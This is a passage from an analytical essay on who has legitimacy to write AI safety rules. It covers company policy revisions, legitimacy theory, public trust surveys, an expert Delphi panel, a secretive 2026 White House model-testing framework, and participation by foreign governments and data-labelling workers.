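A list would show that a rule became weaker, but to judge whether the change was justified, readers also need the evidence behind it, the date the company obtained that evidence, and the name of any model that the old wording would have delayed. For instance, when Anthropic doubled the interval between its tests to six months, it argued that rushing made the tests worse. It could have supported this by having two teams test the same model, one in a hurry and one with more time, and publishing what each found.

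The dates would allow a simple check across many revisions. Suppose a company weakens 20 commitments over five years, and for a tenth of that time one of its rules is holding up a release. If the weakenings had nothing to do with releases, about two would fall in those periods. If twelve did, commercial pressure would be a likely explanation. Another could be that companies learn most about their rules while testing a new model. A company could address suspicion of commercial pressure by stating before the tests which results would lead it to loosen or tighten a rule.

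Anthropic's policy allows the company to publish a new version on the day it takes effect, and SB 53 allows companies to publish a change up to thirty days after making it. Outsiders may therefore not learn of a weaker rule until it already applies. A company could instead tighten its rules immediately but give sixty days' notice before loosening them, so that its staff, regulators and critics had time to object. If a safeguard were blocking urgent work, such as vaccine research during an epidemic, the company could suspend the safeguard at once and publish its reasons the same day.

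## Whose rules people accept as legitimate

Sixty days' notice would give critics time to object to a weaker rule, but the company would still decide whether to listen. Others might accept this because they think the company has a right to decide, or only because they cannot stop it.

Fritz Scharpf, a German political scientist, argued that people might accept a rule because they had a say in making it or because it solves their problems. In 2013 Vivien Schmidt added a third reason, the quality of the rule-making process, which depends on whether the rule-makers work openly, hear different sides fairly and answer for what they do. Schmidt argued that good results can partly make up for a lack of participation, and vice versa, while a good process can't make up for failure on either, but a corrupt or biased one can undermine both. For instance, most voters accept that they don't choose the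 head of a central bank while prices are stable. They might stop accepting it if they learned that the bank had been telling a few investors its decisions in advance, even if prices stayed stable.

Whether people accept a rule-maker is a separate question from whether they should. A popular company could win wide acceptance for a rule that harms people who have never heard of it, and a court may be right to protect an unpopular minority even when most people object. If a survey found that 90 per cent of people trusted a company to write its own rules, that would not show that the company had treated the other 10 per cent fairly.

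### What each author can claim

Rules written by companies have the weakest claim to legitimacy based on public participation. A company's board answers mainly to shareholders, and the people a dangerous model might hurt have no vote. This matters when a rule settles how much risk other people will bear, as a threshold for releasing a model does, though a company hardly needs the public's permission to be more careful than the law requires. Companies can defend their rules by pointing to results, such as how fast OpenAI tightened its precautions in August 2026, but outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Wong adds in *Regulatory gaps and democratic oversight* that governments may later turn company rules into law, along with the corporate priorities behind them. Legislators who lack technical knowledge may find it hard to write different rules.

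Academics know more than most legislators and have less to gain than companies, but neither fact gives them authority over anyone. The philosopher David Estlund replies to experts who think otherwise: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Suppose experts agree that a stricter rule would prevent ten deaths a year from misuse of a model but delay a medical tool that would have saved ten other people. Their training helps them estimate both numbers, but not decide which ten people to protect. Some campaigners have a better claim to speak for others. Union officers, for example, may answer to members who elected them, but even they speak only for their members.

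The thirteen people who wrote the EU code could trace their authority back to voters, through the AI Office that chose them and the legislators who passed the AI Act. But voters have little control over people chosen so indirectly, so the code's legitimacy depends more on a fair procedure than an ordinary law's does. This makes the complaints about private meetings with companies more damaging.

Standards bodies have the most elaborate procedures, with national votes and a public enquiry, but few of the people their standards affect can afford to take part. When a legislature sets minimum requirements and companies write the remaining rules, elected politicians can decide how much risk is acceptable and leave the engineering to the companies. But if the law requires only that the risk be "acceptable", the companies decide how much risk that allows.

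### Whom the public trusts

Surveys show no clear public mandate for either outsiders or companies to write the rules for AI. In August 2024 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 5,410 US adults and found that 62 per cent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. Similarly, 59 per cent had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Pew did not ask whether companies should write the rules, so these figures do not show whom people would prefer to write them. Still, 58 per cent worried more that the government would do too little to regulate AI than that it would go too far.

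Researchers at the University of Queensland, working with the accounting firm KPMG, surveyed about 17,000 people in 17 countries in 2022. Between 76 and 82 per cent had at least some confidence in universities, research institutions and defence organisations to develop, use and govern AI in the public interest. About a third had little or no confidence in governments and companies. This is the best survey evidence that people would accept rules written by outsiders, but the question combined developing, using and governing AI, and someone who trusts a university to do research may not want its professors to make rules. In a larger survey by some of the same researchers in 47 countries, published in 2025, 76 per cent wanted international law on AI, 71 per cent wanted industry and government to regulate it together, and 69 per cent wanted national regulation. Respondents could favour more than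 one of these, and most evidently favoured all three.

Researchers can test whether people care who wrote a rule by showing them the same rule under different names. In 2014 Lucy Atkinson and Sonny Rosenthal ran a similar experiment with environmental labels, showing 233 people labels from either a government or a company, with either specific or vague claims. People consistently trusted labels with specific claims more. The sponsor mattered only for products that people buy without much thought, and for those they preferred the company's label. So the public doesn't always think less of a rule because a company wrote it.

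Other experiments varied how decisions were made. Thomas Bernauer and Robert Gampfer reported in 2013 that people thought international climate policy more legitimate when civil society groups helped make it. Jenny de Fine Licht and colleagues found in 2014, using an imaginary decision in a school, that decision-makers could gain legitimacy by carefully explaining afterwards what they had decided behind closed doors. Full openness gained them more legitimacy than this only when the discussion people saw was unusually fair and reasoned.

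People can also accept companies' rules too readily. Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz (2019) told voters, activists and government officials about companies' voluntary environmental programmes. Even modest programmes made all three groups less supportive of strict laws, especially when every company in an industry had joined. If people react the same way to AI companies' commitments, the public may accept those commitments partly because it has stopped thinking about strict laws as an alternative. However, none of these experiments concerned AI, and a shopper choosing between labels has much less at stake than someone worried about a biological weapon.

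### A panel that rejected self-regulation

Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, surveyed specialists instead of the public. In mid-2024 they ran a Delphi study, in which a panel of experts answers several rounds of questionnaires. They invited 203 people, and 29 answered at least one of the two rounds. The 19 who answered the second round were seven people from think tanks and non-governmental groups, six academics, five EU policymakers and one person from industry.

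One statement in that round was that EU policy "should continue to rely on industry self-regulation" through standards, conformity assessments and codes of practice for general-purpose AI. Of the panel, 80 per cent disagreed (35 per cent strongly) and 10 per cent agreed. One panellist wrote that competition made self-regulation "wholly unsuitable", and complained that developers had promised the UK early access to their models for testing but had not provided it.

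This result is less useful than it looks because the wording labels three quite different arrangements as self-regulation, although national bodies vote on standards and companies did not end up writing the EU code. The panel answered before the Commission had appointed the code's drafters. In the same round, 55 per cent rated "standardization process with industry" as important for keeping the AI Act up to date, so the panel seems to have objected more to relying on industry than to involving it. With 19 respondents, 80 per cent is only about 15 people, and one person from industry could hardly have changed the outcome.

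The panel considered new ways for citizens to take part desirable but not very likely. When Ojanen and colleagues asked the panellists to rank their priorities for AI governance, citizen participation came last.

### The White House testing framework

On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to write a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable AI models before release. *Complaint* (2026), from a lawsuit by Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, sets out the terms. Officials had 60 days to write the framework. Developers would give the government exclusive access to a model for up to 30 days, and "trusted partners" could then use it before everyone else.

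Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply with an export-control directive, and Anthropic suspended two models worldwide. This gave companies a reason to doubt how voluntary the order's measures would be. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

Gioino (2026), in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry 'unpredictable' governance*, cites a Politico report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed a draft of the White House's AI framework in late July and submitted edits. Outsiders don't know which edits officials accepted. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the same companies had not seen the details before a White House meeting on 4 August, so they may have commented on a draft without seeing the final version.

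Accounts also differ on how open that meeting was to smaller companies. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that some attended along with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and others. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, cites Semafor's later report that officials had generally excluded smaller and open-source companies from the preview.

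Outsiders know the framework's contents only through leaks. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk, but does not clearly define either condition. It apparently omits open-weight models, whose developers fear that customers will prefer rivals with government approval. The omission could also help these developers by sparing them a review.

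Knowing the rules early can give a developer an advantage over its competitors. Suppose two developers expect to finish similar closed models on 1 March. One knows that officials want to review a nearly finished model for 30 days, so it plans its last month of work around the review and launches in March. The other learns about the review on 1 March and launches in April. The first developer gets a month's lead for reasons unrelated to the quality or safety of its model.

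#### The case for secrecy

The government has reasonable grounds for keeping part of the process secret. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations* (2026) summarises the White House's argument that some of the evaluation must stay confidential and that national security tests could contain classified information. Secret questions are also harder to train for, as Hassabis recognised in his plan. A foreign intelligence service could learn from published questions what American officials fear most.

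This argument does not cover the whole document. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Trump's order classifies the benchmarking process and the threshold for coverage but not the framework itself. Asked about this, an official said that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone", which is more a refusal than a reason. Publishing the timetable, the legal authority, how officials choose trusted partners or a company's right of appeal would not help anyone cheat on a test. The US government already publishes its criteria for granting security clearances while keeping individual files confidential.

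Critics of the secrecy mostly accepted this distinction. In August, five Democratic senators asked the administration for an unclassified answer, with a classified annex if necessary (U.S. Senate, 2026). On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups asked Trump to publish the framework. The groups ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the liberal Center for American Progress. They conceded that officials might withhold some portions, but warned that sharing the text only with the largest companies could lead to regulatory capture.

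Protect Democracy requested the text in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. Two weeks later the government released 132 pages, nearly all of them redacted (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The two sides reached an agreement that month, but by early November 2026 the administration had declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Nobody had reported a release by early December.

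#### The framework on the three grounds

The framework has a better claim to legitimacy through participation than any company's policy, because an elected president ordered it. But Congress did not vote on it, and the known comments came from three companies that it would regulate. It does badly on procedure. De Fine Licht's experiment suggests that people may accept decisions made in private if they get a careful explanation afterwards, but the White House has offered very little explanation.

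The only argument that might excuse the government's secretive procedure for testing AI models is that it catches dangerous ones, and the secrecy weakens that argument too, because the public cannot easily find out whether it does. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that officials had told the government's AI testing centre to pause its public reports. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the centre, supposedly an independent part of the Commerce Department, had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

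### Acceptance across borders

American rules for AI affect people who cannot vote in American elections. Anthropic's foreign customers lost access to two models in June because of a decision their own governments had no part in. The senators warned that foreign customers would plan around such uncertainty, perhaps by adopting Chinese models. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told Gioino that those models attracted customers more by their low cost, though unpredictability in Washington made the problem worse.

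In early 2025 Pew asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 55 per cent trusted their own government, 53 per cent the EU, 37 per cent the United States and 27 per cent China. A standards body dominated by American companies would start with low trust abroad.

Trade law would probably not require foreign governments to follow such a body's rules either. World trade rules favour international standards, but in 2012 the World Trade Organization's appeal judges held that a dolphin-protection scheme did not count as an international standards body, because countries could join only by invitation. A group of American AI companies would probably not qualify for the same reason.

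A similar dispute arose over the internet's domain name system. ICANN, a non-profit in California, coordinates the system, and the US Commerce Department supervised part of its work until 2016, when the United States gave up that role after years of objections from other governments. Plans modelled on FINRA, the stockbrokers' regulator, could face the same objection. Federal supervision would make an AI standards body more accountable to Americans, but it would also give other governments more reason to see the body as an arm of American policy. The companies' planned Standards Authority avoids this problem only because it would answer to no government. Giving foreign regulators seats on the board and publishing its drafts would help more.

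Many governments are missing from the international alternatives too. In 2024, a United Nations advisory body reviewed membership in seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries belonged to all of them and 118, mostly poorer countries, belonged to none. Those 118 are unlikely to have a frontier developer, but their citizens use frontier models and could suffer from a cyberattack or an epidemic that one of these models made possible.

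Drafters also rarely hear from the workers who label data. In 2023 Time magazine reported that a contractor for OpenAI had paid workers in Kenya less than $2 an hour to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for a filter OpenAI was building. A rule that requires companies to filter out more harmful material could therefore create more of this work. Engineers and rights lawyers might not think of that, but the workers could propose limits on exposure or point out where tired people label carelessly. Drafters could find such workers easily, since more than 150 content moderators in Nairobi voted in 2023 to form a union.

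### Does participation cost speed or strictness?

Wider participation seems to slow down rule-writing. The White House wrote its framework in two months with comments from a few companies, while the EU code took eleven months and involved much wider consultation. The EU code also covers more subjects, so consultation explains only part of the difference. A lawsuit has since taken up some of the time the White House saved.

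It is less clear whether involving more people makes rules stricter. The Montréal Declaration had hundreds of contributors but commits its signatories to little. On the European AI standards committee, however, objections to ISO/IEC 42001 led to a stricter text than the American companies wanted. A wide process may produce vague principles when everyone has to agree, but stricter rules when it includes someone willing to block a weak text.

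Even a large consultation can leave the organiser in charge. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. The public's principles overlapped by roughly half with those Anthropic had written itself. A model trained on the public's version showed less social bias in tests than one trained on Anthropic's, and was about as capable. This suggests that public participation need not make a model worse, but Anthropic still decided what to ask and what to do with the answers.

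A survey experiment could show whether participation in writing rules increases acceptance of them. Researchers would show everyone the same rule for testing AI models, but vary whether a company, a group of academics, a government panel or a mixed committee had written it, and whether the drafting was open or closed. They would need about 1,600 people for each author, or 6,400 in all, to detect a difference of five percentage points. The sample should include many people who would lose from the rule, such as staff at small developers, because people who like a rule will probably accept it whoever wrote it.

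Measuring the drawbacks of open consultation would require drafting real rules. A regulator with a dozen narrow rules to write could choose six by lottery, as proposed for comparing strictness, and put them out to open consultation. It could give the rest to small expert panels, then compare how quickly the rules were written, how strict they were and how widely they were adopted. A sample this small would reveal only large differences. If consultation added three months and won over nobody who had opposed the rules, the remaining argument for it would be that people deserve a say in the risks they bear.
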